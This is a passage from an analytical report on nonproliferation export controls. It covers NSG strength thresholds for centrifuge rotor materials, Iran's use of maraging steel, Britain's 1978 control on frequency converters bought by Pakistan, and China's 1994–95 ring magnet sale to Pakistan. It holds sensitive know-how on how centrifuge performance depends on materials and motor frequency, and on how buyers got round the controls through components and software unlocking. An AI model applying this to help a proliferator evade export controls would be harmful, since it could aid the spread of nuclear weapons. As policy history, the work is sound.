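A strength threshold should be low enough to include any material worth using in a rotor and high enough to exclude what most other customers buy. For some materials no threshold can do both, so the NSG adds conditions on shape.

The aviation industry uses large quantities of aluminium alloys with strengths above 460 megapascals, including 7075, the alloy in the IR-1's rotor. The dual-use list therefore covers strong aluminium only in tubes and solid cylinders more than 75 millimetres across, which leaves out the sheet and plate used in aircraft wings. The list applies the same shape test to strong titanium, which is used in aircraft, chemical equipment and surgical implants. Some products unrelated to enrichment still meet the test. Rocket bodies, for example, are also aluminium tubes, which was central to the dispute over Iraq's orders between 2001 and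 2003.

Fewer ordinary products need maraging steel, so the list covers it in any shape and exempts only pieces measuring 75 millimetres or less in every dimension. The Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid*, a guide for American officials who manage sensitive government property, pictures two ordinary uses, an industrial die and a crankshaft. It also explains that the steel's grade numbers give its strength in thousands of pounds per square inch. Grade 250 has a strength of 1,724 megapascals and grade 300 has 2,068, so the NSG's threshold of 1,950 falls between them.

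Grade 250 maraging steel falls below the nuclear threshold, which leaves a good deal of trade outside the nuclear controls. SAE International's *AMS6512C Steel Bars, Forgings, Tubing, and Rings*, an aerospace industry standard, specifies the grade for aircraft parts that must be very strong and may need welding. It can still require a licence for other reasons. The United States controls grade 250 in some shapes, such as thin sheet, under a separate entry on missiles.

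Carbon fibre is used in aircraft, wind turbines, racing bicycles and fishing rods. The dual-use list covers only fibre that passes a high threshold for either strength or stiffness relative to its weight. It covers resin-soaked tape only up to 15 millimetres wide, probably because narrow tape is suited to winding tubes, while makers of aircraft panels and boat hulls can use broad sheets. It exempts one chemically treated form of aramid, the synthetic fibre used in body armour.

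The trigger list sets a much lower strength threshold, 76,200 metres, for fibres of every kind. It can do so because it covers only parts especially designed or prepared for centrifuges. The low threshold therefore does not affect manufacturers of products such as fishing rods.

The metal entries on both lists cover metal "capable of" the stated strength, and the dual-use list explains that this applies before or after heat treatment. Manufacturers often harden these alloys by heating them after delivery, so if the controls applied only to the metal's strength at shipment, a seller could export it soft and leave the hardening to the customer.

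### A small change in the steel threshold

The NSG lowered the threshold for maraging steel in its dual-use list from 2,050 to 1,950 megapascals at its 2012 meeting, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings* (2014) brought the change into American export rules. The figure in the trigger list fell by the same amount.

The formula gives a speed of about 503 metres per second for the old threshold and about 491 for the new one, so a centrifuge builder using steel just below the old threshold would have lost very little speed. Another possible reason for the change is that grade 300 is nominally less than one per cent stronger than the old threshold, so a batch slightly weaker than its label could have fallen outside the control. Grade 300 is about 6 per cent above the new threshold. Grade 250 is still well below it, so the NSG could make this correction without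 restricting much more ordinary trade.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has adjusted size limits as well as strength limits. In its review of 2010 to 2013, it raised the maximum diameter in the trigger list's centrifuge entries from 400 to 650 millimetres. It also extended the dual-use entry for filament-winding machines, which wind fibre into tubes, to cover wider and shorter tubes. The group changed the entry for finished composite tubes only after its 2022 meeting, to match the new diameter, according to its note on that amendment. For roughly a decade, a wide composite tube could therefore fall outside the dual-use entry even though the trigger list covered rotors of that size.

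In September 2014, King's College London's *US adopts updated NSG control list* noted that the European Union had fallen behind the United States in adopting the changes. Until the EU adopted them, the same steel could need a nuclear-related licence in one jurisdiction but not the other.

### Slower machines and other materials

A centrifuge material just below a threshold is still useful, because a buyer who cannot get the best material can use a weaker one and run the centrifuges more slowly. Speed depends on the square root of strength, so a material that is 10 per cent weaker but no lighter lowers the speed limit by only about 5 per cent. Each machine then does 10 per cent less work under the square rule, or 19 per cent less under the fourth-power rule, and the owner needs 11 to 23 per cent more machines to make up the difference.

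Falling all the way back from maraging steel to aluminium is much more expensive, as the P-1 and P-2 show, because a plant then needs many more machines. More machines need more bearings, motors and casings, and making or buying these creates more opportunities for someone to notice. This helps to explain why some states go to great trouble to import materials that, by Kemp's account, a basic centrifuge does not require.

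Buyers can also switch to a different strong material, and the replacement may be better than the original. Iran based its second-generation centrifuges on Pakistan's P-2, which had a steel rotor. According to La Radioactivité's *Technical Challenges*, Iran's version, the IR-2, had a carbon-fibre rotor instead, which was believed to withstand the forces of rotation much better than the special steel first considered. Iran may have made the change because it could not get the steel, because it wanted the speed, or both. Either way, a control on steel alone would not have held Iran back. The control list also has to include carbon fibre and the machines that wind it. Iraq's earlier programme had sought both steel and carbon fibre.

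### Iran's bellows

Iran still needed maraging steel after replacing the rotor tube, because its IR-2m, a later version of the IR-2, used the steel for the bellows. Burkhard and Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security reported in *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel* that Iran had gone years without making any of these machines, which led to speculation that it had run short of the steel.

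Iran first declared carbon-fibre bellows for the IR-6, widely regarded as its most promising centrifuge. If maraging steel was scarce, this would have removed the need for it. But IAEA reports and a video released by Iran's atomic energy organisation in 2021 showed renewed interest in metal bellows, including for the IR-6. Burkhard and Albright infer that the metal was maraging steel, the most logical choice. They also cite the 2021 announcement of a Persian translation of a British textbook on maraging steels, which the Iranian university promoted as relevant to the nuclear industry. The book is weak evidence about supply because it does not explain how to make the steel.

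Disappointment with carbon-fibre bellows could explain the return to metal, since a bellows has to flex and carbon fibre is better suited to a stiff tube. The IR-6 did perform below expectations. In *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development*, Albright and Burkhard found that it achieved about half the theoretical output of a single machine. They blame either the design or a lack of high-quality components, so the cause could be something other than the bellows.

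Iran also deployed the IR-6 late. An Iranian law of December 2020 called for 1,000 machines by late 2021, but Iran had installed only about 545 by late May 2022, as Albright and Burkhard (2022) reported in *Video Walk-Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*. A shortage of steel or good carbon fibre could have caused the delay, as could the attacks on Iran's centrifuge workshops in the same period. The total does not show how much each contributed.

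The apparent bottleneck in the IR-2m did not last. The Taipei Times (2022) reported in October that, according to the IAEA, Iran had finished installing six cascades of IR-2m machines, none of which had been complete at the end of August. Unless Iran had enough machines or bellows in storage, it must have found more steel or another material. Burkhard and Albright had already suggested that Iran might have learned to make high-grade maraging steel or found a foreign supplier willing to defy the controls. Other governments could apply pressure only if the steel came from a foreign supplier.

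Outsiders have known even less since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, destroying or badly damaging them. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Attackers hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), again asks Iran for the status of its enrichment plants. Iran declared another plant, at Isfahan, the day before the June 2025 bombing began, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. Without access, inspectors cannot establish how many IR-2m and IR-6 machines survive or which material Iran now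 uses for their bellows.

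## Frequency converters: an ordinary industrial part as a chokepoint

Even the strongest rotor needs a motor that can turn it fast enough, and a motor plugged straight into the mains cannot. The number of turns a rotor makes each second is its wall speed divided by its circumference:

f = v / πd

where v is the wall speed and d is the diameter. Take a generic rotor 10 centimetres across with a wall speed of 330 metres per second. Its circumference is about 31 centimetres, so it turns about 1,050 times a second.

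In the simplest alternating-current motor, the magnetic field rotates once per cycle of the current and pulls the rotor with it. Mains current completes only 50 or 60 cycles a second (hertz). At 50 hertz, the wall of the same rotor would move at about 16 metres per second, roughly the speed of a car in town. Motors with more magnetic poles turn even more slowly.

A frequency converter supplies the faster current. It turns mains electricity into direct current, then switches that current rapidly back and forth to make alternating current at whatever frequency the operator chooses. The operator starts at a low frequency and raises it to speed up the rotor. After that, the frequency has to stay very steady to avoid overstraining the rotor wall or letting the rotor drift towards a critical speed. One large converter can feed many centrifuges, so a plant needs far fewer converters than rotors.

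Industry uses frequency converters, which British officials in the 1970s called inverters, wherever a motor has to run at varying speeds. Stewart gives lifts as an everyday example and notes that only some types of converter reach the frequencies centrifuges need. Converters were "grey area" goods, on which the NSG had reached no agreement when Pakistan began to buy them.

### Pakistan's orders from Emerson

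In 1976 the British government learnt that Pakistan wanted inverters for its ordnance factory at Rawalpindi. The seller was Emerson Electric Industrial Controls of Swindon, part of an American group. Officials had reasons to suspect a centrifuge plant but could find no way under British law to stop the export, so they did nothing. British diplomats admitted this in a paper they gave the State Department in March 1978. Locke forwarded it to Joseph Nye, Carter's non-proliferation chief, in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (1978).

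The diplomats had raised the old sale because Pakistan had asked Emerson for more inverters of a similar kind. The specification had changed slightly, and technical experts in London now leaned further towards the view that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant. An American and a West German company were competing for the order. The British thought they had heard early enough this time to amend their regulations and block the export. They asked whether Washington thought the NSG's trigger list covered inverters. Locke, a State Department official, answered that inverters might fall within the spirit of the list "if not the letter". He also told them that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges.

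NonProArchive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), an online summary of part of the Foreign Office's files on the case, covers a news item that put the new order at £1.25 million for 12 large inverters. Pakistan placed the order indirectly, with a British company, Weargate Engineering, acting as its supply agent. A West German company, Team Industries, also took part. According to Ernst Martin, who reported on the affair for German television in 1979, the Pakistani embassy insisted that the inverters were for a textile mill. Team Industries confirmed the deal and said it was legal, which seems to have been true under the rules of the time.

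Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, brought the sale into the open on 21 July 1978, when he asked whether the government had considered the German company's purchase of inverters for Pakistan (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*, 1978). Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that it had, and that Britain had since begun to control equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants. The new rule did little to control inverters, because they had other uses. Five days later Edmund Dell, the trade secretary, denied having approved the supply and explained that Emerson needed a licence only if the goods were on the existing control list (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 July 1978 vol 954 c787W*, 1978).

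Martin credited Allaun's questions with making the government tighten its rules. Locke's memorandum is evidence that officials had the idea of tightening them nearly four months before Allaun spoke, though publicity may have hurried them. They had still not settled the matter when a consignment of Emerson equipment left Tilbury docks for Pakistan in August.

The contents of the consignment are still disputed. NonProArchive's *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a government letter that called it a common industrial power supply system unrelated to the contract. Emerson had told officials the same, according to NonProArchive's *Page 38 from FCO 37/2114* (2023), so the assurance may have relied on the word of the company that wanted to make the sale. In July 1979 Allaun told Parliament that the shipment had turned out to be relevant to Pakistan's weapons programme. Cecil Parkinson, a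 trade minister in the new Conservative government, said only that he could not account for the previous government's decision, as Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979) records.

Two days later Allaun said a third of the order had reached Pakistan, which would be four inverters if the order was for 12. Parkinson neither confirmed nor denied it. The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) also concludes that Britain acted too late to halt a shipment, but it relies on a later book rather than a shipping document. Pakistan already had Emerson inverters from its earlier contract, regardless of what left Tilbury that August.

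### Copying against buying

In the autumn of 1978 British officials argued over whether controlling inverter exports was worthwhile. The objections came mainly from the trade side. NonProArchive's *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises one letter objecting that inverters had many industrial uses, so officials would have to make many decisions and would need information about each customer. Several other countries also made inverters. Britain might break contracts and refuse honest buyers and still do no more than delay Pakistan.

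Stewart quotes a Department of Trade official who wrote in October that his doubts were as strong as in September. He still agreed to a control because it seemed "the only practicable way of preventing this export", on the understanding that Britain would refuse a licence only when the inverters could work with centrifuges and the buyer was likely to use them that way. The NSG later adopted much the same compromise in its dual-use guidelines, which use a test of "unacceptable risk".

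In NonProArchive's *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113*, Emerson argued that the patented features of its design had no special connection with centrifuges and that other companies could make something equivalent. It said the customer already owned similar inverters, had full information about their design, and had engineers trained to use, maintain and repair them. The customer could therefore ask an ordinary electronics manufacturer for copies or assemble its own from parts on the market. It could even do without electronic inverters, because electrical companies all over the world made rotating generators that produced high-frequency current. Against the small benefit of stopping the sale, Emerson set lost jobs, lost profits and the damages it might owe for breaking the contract.

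Emerson had an interest in the outcome, but the Foreign Office accepted much of its argument. NonProArchive's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023) shows that the department recognised that Pakistan had the technology to produce inverters, and that delay might be the best achievable result. Officials disagreed with the company about timing. A confidential note in NonProArchive's *Page 86 from FCO 372113* held that Pakistan would need significantly longer to learn to make inverters than to buy them ready-made.

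The two positions are compatible. Emerson was describing what Pakistan could do eventually, and the officials were describing how long it would take. A control could delay Pakistan only by the extra time it needed to copy the converters instead of buying them. An engineer with a working example, a manual and some training will copy a machine faster than one who starts from a textbook, so the British sale that nobody could stop in 1976 reduced the delay that the later refusal could cause.

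The head of Uranit, the German partner in Urenco, took a similar view of centrifuges in general when Martin interviewed him. He thought a country that could build a car could build at least a primitive centrifuge, and that buying parts abroad would only speed this up. He was arguing for relying on politics and inspection instead of technical barriers. But because buying parts abroad saved time, officials who wanted time for politics to work had reason to make it harder.

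Ministers sided with the Foreign Office. They decided to require licences for inverters and to refuse one for Pakistan's order. According to NonProArchive's *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023), they had hoped to tell Pakistan before the news came out. The advice was to present the measure as a general control and not to mention specific suspicions about Pakistan for the time being.

The control took effect on 9 November 1978. According to Parkinson in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979), it required a licence for any inverter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz, whatever the destination. (A multi-phase supply carries several currents slightly out of step, which makes a magnetic field rotate.) For a rotor 10 centimetres across, those frequencies correspond to wall speeds of about 190 to 630 metres per second, which include the working speed of every metal rotor.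 Allaun said that Emerson had by then finished the rest of the order and still had it in the factory, and he worried that an intermediary might get it out.

### Asking the other sellers

A British refusal would achieve little if Pakistan took its order to one of Emerson's competitors. NonProArchive's *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* records that officials wanted to prevent this both to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to protect the commercial position of Emerson, the British manufacturer, once it could not sell.

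Stewart describes how the British ranked the countries Pakistan might turn to:

| British assessment in 1978 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Known to make suitable inverters | United States, West Germany, Netherlands, France, Switzerland |
| Probably able to make them | Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden, Italy |
| Could make them if they wished | Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, South Korea, South Africa, Brazil, Spain |

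Pakistan's presence on the list supports Emerson's argument. A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers can provide and the buyer cannot quickly replace. By Britain's own count, at least 21 countries could provide frequency converters or learn to.

The British approached the known and probable makers of inverters. Stewart writes that they left the others alone, but American cables in the National Security Archive's collection describe the British ambassador in Madrid apparently raising inverters with a Spanish official, who agreed on the need to "block all loopholes". The British did avoid the Soviet Union, because they were unsure whether its dislike of proliferation outweighed its wish for influence in Pakistan. The Americans, who were making parallel approaches about Pakistan's attempts to extract plutonium, had a similar worry about countries close to a bomb of their own. Some of these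 might refuse to help or might warn Pakistan, as the State Department's *Pakistan Proliferation Problem* (1978) explains, and a request to withhold a part also tells the recipient what the buyer is after.

The replies were mostly encouraging, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023), but Japan had no means at the time of restricting inverters and was still considering whether to cooperate. Sweden worried about the difficulty of controlling goods that were not on the NSG's trigger list. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. In August 1981 Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed the campaign and recorded that it had taken a series of American approaches to persuade West Germany to halt exports of inverters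 and other goods. The diversion the British had feared therefore did happen, at least in part.

Pakistan was also moving towards the do-it-yourself route that Emerson had predicted. Britain had extended its control in 1979 to the parts and sub-assemblies of high-frequency inverters (Hansard, *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W*, 1979). In July 1980, two members of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission travelled secretly to Montreal with a list of parts for a high-frequency inverter, and two small firms there bought the parts from the manufacturers. This account comes from the Indian newspaper DNA and goes back to Canadian court records.

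Nearly two years after the British ban, a Pakistani organisation was still trying to assemble inverters from foreign parts. That fits the officials' view that copying would be slow but doesn't prove it, since the parts could have been for an expansion or for spares, and Pakistan may have had enough finished inverters for its first machines. The CIA warned in December 1978 that Pakistan might succeed in acquiring the main components it still lacked, and the National Security Archive judges the British approach "too little, too late".

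In 1980 Emerson itself told the Department of Energy about another possible order for Pakistan. NonProArchive's *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) describes a company that had lost money on the Weargate contract and was willing to take the new business, but knew how the sale would look if it became public. Officials discussed amending the control order again, which suggests that it did not cover these inverters. The possible sale came to light because the company feared a second scandal, not because of the control threshold.

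### What the lists cover today

The NSG's present entries descend recognisably from the British control, with the same 600-hertz floor. The British column below follows ministers' descriptions to Parliament.

| Condition | British control, 1978–1979 | NSG dual-use list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 600 to 2,000 hertz | 600 hertz or more |
| Output | Multi-phase | Multi-phase |
| Power | None given | At least 40 volt-amperes |
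| Steadiness | None given | Frequency control better than 0.2 per cent |
| Parts | Parts, components and sub-assemblies | General note only |
| Software and codes | None given | Covered if specially designed for certain purposes |

The 600-hertz floor leaves a margin below the speeds useful for enrichment. At that frequency, the wall of a rotor 10 centimetres in diameter moves at about 190 metres per second. Under Dirac's fourth-power rule, the rotor could do only about a tenth of the separative work it could do at 330 metres per second. Lifts, pumps and fans run at much lower frequencies, so most of the trade in converters falls outside the controls.

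The steadiness test exempts some more converters. At 1,050 turns a second, a tolerance of 0.2 per cent is about two turns a second. The power test exempts very few, because 40 volt-amperes is less than an old-fashioned light bulb draws.

Whether a product is controlled does not depend on its catalogue name. The Nuclear Suppliers Group warns in a technical note that equipment sold as variable speed drives, alternating-current power supplies or electronic test equipment may meet the entry's description. The entry also covers generators, which addresses Emerson's point that rotating machinery can do the same job.

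Converters built into other products need separate rules, or every fast machine tool would require a nuclear licence. The list controls a built-in converter only if it would still meet the performance criteria once removed. Under a general note, the product is then controlled if the converter is its principal element, judged by quantity, value and know-how. A milling machine with one converter in its cabinet would normally be exempt, but a cheap cabinet sold mainly for the converters inside it would be controlled.

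The NSG is vaguer about components than Britain was in 1979. Another general note says that nobody should defeat the controls by shipping components, and that each government will act "as it can" while suppliers keep looking for a workable definition. Components are hard to define because an inverter consists largely of electronic parts used in thousands of other products, but shipping components is the method the buyers in Montreal used.

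### Unlocking a limited converter

In the 1970s a frequency converter's circuits largely fixed what it could do. A modern manufacturer can use the same electronics for every customer and set each converter's maximum frequency in software, so two converters with identical hardware can fall on opposite sides of the 600-hertz line. Under the NSG's rules, the exporting government decides whether a converter meets the tests, "taking into account hardware and software constraints". A converter that its software holds below 600 hertz may therefore leave the country without a nuclear licence.

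A customer could get around that exemption by buying the unlocking code later, so the dual-use list also controls software, encryption keys and codes specially designed to raise an unlisted converter to the listed performance. Two other entries cover software that improves a listed converter and software specially designed to operate one.

The arrangement lets manufacturers sell speed-limited drives freely and restricts licensing to the few customers who want more speed. It also gives the authorities a second chance to examine the buyer. A company that bought drives for conveyor belts, for example, would need to explain why it now wants to run them at 1,000 hertz.

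But an unlocking code is much harder to intercept than a shipped converter. In 1979 Parkinson told Parliament that control over exports "is exercised at the ports". A code sent by email doesn't pass through a port, so enforcement depends almost entirely on the manufacturer knowing that the code needs a licence and asking why the customer wants it. The NSG also exempts software that is in the public domain, or that shops sell without restriction for customers to install themselves. The control therefore works only if manufacturers keep their unlocking software restricted and customers cannot remove the limit in some other way.

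### More drives, more makers

The Department of Trade's 1978 objections have grown stronger since. Power electronics have become cheap, and variable-frequency drives are now standard equipment in factories. High-frequency converters have ordinary buyers too. Six hundred hertz corresponds to 36,000 revolutions a minute in the simplest motor, and the spindles that engrave metal or drill circuit boards commonly turn faster than that.

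This weakens the control. There are more sellers to persuade, and some will be in countries that do not follow the NSG's guidelines. Machine shops request 1,000-hertz drives every week, so the officer learns less about a buyer from such an order. Raising the frequency floor would relieve the machine shops but would let through converters that suit centrifuges, because the two uses need overlapping frequencies. A tighter steadiness test would not separate the two uses for long either, since digital electronics hold a frequency steady cheaply. The officer still has to ask the questions about purpose and customer that the Department of Trade found so burdensome.

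Domestic production weakens the chokepoint further. Iran was on Britain's 1978 list of countries that could make inverters if they wished, and it seems to have done so later. The best-known evidence is indirect. In 2010 Symantec, a computer security company, found that the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, checked for converters from two manufacturers, one in Finland and the other in Tehran. The attackers evidently expected to find both Iranian and imported converters in the plant, so local production had probably not completely replaced foreign supply.

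A Tehran nameplate on a converter doesn't show where the electronics inside came from. Iranian engineers could have designed and assembled it around imported power transistors and control chips, much as Pakistan's did with the parts from Montreal. It is unclear how much Iran still depends on such imports. If it does, suppliers could in principle control the components instead of the converter, but those components are also used in washing machines, solar panels and electric cars.

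## Ring magnets: China's sale to Pakistan and the problem of an unwilling supplier state

Most of the countries that sold Pakistan frequency converters in the 1970s later agreed to restrict their export. In the mid-1990s Pakistan bought another centrifuge part, ring magnets, from a company owned by the Chinese government. China had joined the NPT in 1992 but belonged to neither the Zangger Committee nor the NSG, and its export controls were rudimentary.

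### The magnet and the bearing

In the magnetic bearing at the top of a centrifuge, a ring magnet fixed to the casing pulls on a magnet or piece of iron attached to the rotor. The pull steadies the rotor and takes some of its weight off the pivot at the bottom. The ring sits in a housing with a damping medium, which absorbs the rotor's wobble.

The trigger list covers the complete bearing. The entry in the American version, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in August 2026, describes "an annular magnet suspended within a housing". An annular magnet is a ring magnet, and the entry mentions it only as part of the assembly. The State Department explained in written answers of May 1996 that loose ring magnets were therefore not internationally controlled, although they were the "principal component" of bearings that were. The answers are printed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's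 *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (1996).

Stereo equipment and windscreen wipers also use ring magnets, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* pointed out, which is a practical reason to leave loose magnets off the list. Pakistan's magnets were different because the maker had built them to fit Pakistan's centrifuges.

The NSG's general note against shipping components separately did not help in this case. The IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995) published the decision to adopt the note in October 1995, some months after China's last known shipment. The note also applied only to governments that had accepted the guidelines.

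### Five thousand magnets

*China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2006), a report for Congress, identifies the seller as the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. The buyer was the Khan Research Laboratories at Kahuta, where Pakistan enriched uranium without international inspection. The laboratories paid about $70,000 for about 5,000 magnets, or $14 each.

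Accounts differ on when the sale took place, partly because some date the contract and others the delivery. Bill Gertz, the *Washington Times* reporter who broke the story, wrote in an article for the Hoover Institution that the parties completed the deal in December 1994. His first newspaper report put the sale in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995, which fits both dates and agrees with the State Department's account.

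The purpose of the magnets is also uncertain. Senator Larry Pressler took the sale as proof that Pakistan was expanding its weapons capability. The Congressional Research Service cites a trade-press report that the magnets were a reserve supply for the existing plant. Outside observers cannot distinguish a large order of spares from a large order for new machines.

This was probably not China's first such sale. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Bombs from Beijing* (1991) mentions reports from 1989 that China had supplied special magnets for the Kahuta centrifuges. China had also given Pakistan a tested bomb design and weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s, according to Lincy (2021), in *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"*. But it did those things before it joined the NPT.

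American intelligence learned of the 1994 deal from an intercepted communication, which Gertz dates to December 1995. Pakistan had received the last of the magnets about six months earlier. The purchase revealed something about Pakistan's enrichment programme, but too late for anyone to stop the delivery.

### A small sale and ten billion dollars of trade

Gertz's story appeared on 5 February 1996, and the *Washington Post* followed two days later. Pressler had both articles printed in the Senate record, in *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (Pressler, 1996). According to the *Post*, a 1994 law could require President Clinton either to block new loan guarantees from the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, or to waive the penalty formally. Nearly $10 billion of American business in China, more than 100,000 times the price of the magnets, depended on those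 guarantees. Boeing, AT&T and Westinghouse stood to lose business.

The story was also awkward for Congress. In 1995 Congress had relaxed a ban on aid to Pakistan so that the US government could deliver military equipment worth more than $370 million. Pressler believed it would not have done so if members had known about the magnets.

A Chinese vice foreign minister did not deny the sale but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". A Foreign Ministry spokesman then said that China had never transferred equipment for producing nuclear weapons to any country. In the later negotiations, Chinese officials would neither confirm nor deny the sale.

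At the end of February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked the bank to suspend new financing for China for a month while he gathered evidence. Robert Einhorn, a senior non-proliferation official at the State Department, later said the government had acted for three months as if sanctions were in force. Gertz says the suspension lasted only thirty days and did not affect existing loans. The bank approved a guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft by mid-April, so Einhorn's figure can be right only if an informal pause began before Christopher's request.

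Clinton's advisers disagreed about the evidence. John Deutch, the director of the CIA, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. Officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the trade representative's office said there was no solid proof. The Congressional Research Service notes that the doubters came from departments with an interest in promoting trade.

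The United States had other pressing business with China. Christopher wanted Chinese support for talks on a Korean peace treaty. In March China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States had sent two aircraft carriers. A decision on separate trade penalties for copyright piracy was due within days of the eventual settlement.

The State Department announced that settlement on 10 May. It imposed no sanctions because it had found insufficient basis to conclude that China's government had wilfully helped Pakistan. The next day, China's Foreign Ministry stated that "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities". The Chinese statement did not mention magnets, but the American one reported that Chinese officials had confirmed that their policy would rule out magnet sales to such facilities. China had refused repeated American requests to make broader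 promises in public.

### What the law required

Under the NPT's rule on exports, China could sell the magnets without safeguards only if they were not equipment "especially designed or prepared" for enrichment. Chinese officials argued that the magnets were not on the trigger list. According to Cupitt and Murayama's *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China 1998* (1999), the officials pointed out that "ring magnets" were not listed separately. American negotiators conceded this but argued that the sale violated the spirit of the treaty.

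The Americans conceded more than they had to. According to a description of the Zangger Committee reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), the committee's understandings, on which its trigger list rests, "have no status in international law". If a part's absence from the list cannot settle what the treaty allows, a magnet built to fit a centrifuge could still count as especially designed equipment. China could answer that one part of a bearing is not "equipment". The treaty does not define that word, and no court ruled on the question.

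Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project, argued at a Senate hearing in April 1997 that the sale broke two articles of the treaty (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Proliferation*, 1997). He said China had exported the magnets without requiring inspection, which Article III forbids, and had helped another country to make nuclear weapons, which Article I forbids. The State Department never declared a breach. It told the Senate that a sale by a Chinese company and a treaty violation by China were legally separate questions.

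Under American law, the issue was instead the Chinese government's intent, because the bank's guarantees would stop only if a country had "willfully" aided an uninspected nuclear programme. Einhorn first told the 1997 hearing that the sale did not meet this test. When Senator Carl Levin pressed him, he corrected himself and said the department had been unable to determine whether the central government acted wilfully.

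Milhollin also cited a narrower penalty, which bars a seller from American government contracts if it knowingly and materially helps such a programme. This penalty depends on what the company knew, so it could apply even without proof that senior officials knew of the sale. American officials had considered imposing sanctions on the China National Nuclear Corporation alone but did not.

### Two views of the settlement

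Einhorn defended the settlement. He found it credible that Beijing's leaders had not known of the sale, because it was tiny and Chinese rules treated magnets as ordinary commercial goods. Legal sanctions required a higher standard of proof than a policy decision would. He also thought the threat of sanctions often achieved more than the sanctions themselves, since a country already under penalty has less reason to change its behaviour. By his account, the threat in this case had helped produce the May promise, which China so far appeared to be taking seriously. Chinese officials also said they had removed the man responsible for the sale.

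In its written answers, the State Department added that sanctions would probably fail. China would retaliate, European and Japanese companies would take the lost business, and no Chinese official would want to be seen giving in to the United States. Pakistan regarded its military programmes as essential and was unlikely to change course either. The department insisted that these forecasts played no part in deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

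Critics came from both parties. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican, did not see how a Chinese state company could have made the sale without its government's knowledge. He thought that repeated decisions not to impose sanctions taught China that American law was "immaterial". Levin, a Democrat, said the evidence in such cases was "clear enough for me". Nancy Pelosi, then a Democratic member of the House intelligence committee, objected that public money could now support loans to help the corporation whose subsidiary had sold the magnets.

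Milhollin argued that mid-level Chinese officials, at least, must have known of the sale, and that governments can act only through the people they employ. He also thought pressure could work, since China had made concessions when the United States threatened tariffs on more than $1 billion of Chinese goods over piracy. He said the U.S. government had done more to protect Hollywood videos than to stop the spread of weapons.

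Some of the criticism did not address the disputed question of what senior leaders knew. In *Transfer of Nuclear Technology to Third Countries* (Thomas 1996), Senator Craig Thomas called the intelligence he had seen "overwhelming", but he was describing evidence that the sale took place, which American officials hardly doubted. Einhorn's account of what senior leaders knew is plausible, but it does much less to excuse a state nuclear company that made parts to fit a foreign centrifuge.

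The legal test also rewarded weak supervision, because the less a government checked its exporters, the harder it was to prove that it had acted wilfully. Einhorn told the senators that a long failure to control exports would itself become a conscious choice. In September 1996 Congress amended the law on the bank's loans to cover "persons" as well as countries, presumably so that a case against a company would no longer depend on what its government knew.

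### Why one willing seller is enough

If every NSG government had refused to sell these magnets, Pakistan could still have bought them from China. Gertz describes China as the world's leading producer of them, so the most important supplier was outside the controls. Even full Chinese cooperation might only have delayed Pakistan. American officials tacitly admitted that Pakistan could make the magnets itself, and the Los Angeles Times expected it to do so once the Chinese supply stopped.

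Governments inside the system could not refuse a licence for an export from China. They could only penalise China in other ways, which also hurt their own companies. James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, supported tougher action on Chinese missile sales but thought it unrealistic to withdraw $10 billion to $20 billion of loans over a small sale of magnets. He preferred penalties that matched the offence. In 1991 the United States had withheld satellites and supercomputers from China over its missile sales to Pakistan, and China paused the sales for about eleven months. Lilley said this could not be repeated because China had since found other sellers.

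Sanctions over Chinese transfers appear to have been rare in the 1990s. A table prepared for the 1997 hearing by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs lists ten reported Chinese transfers of nuclear, missile or chemical goods since 1992. The United States imposed sanctions over one of them, a missile case.

### China joins the suppliers

The Chinese defence helped American negotiators, because if Beijing really had not known that a state company was supplying a foreign weapons programme, it needed better export controls. Cupitt and Murayama report that several Clinton administration officials regarded the case as the turning point in cooperation with China on nuclear exports.

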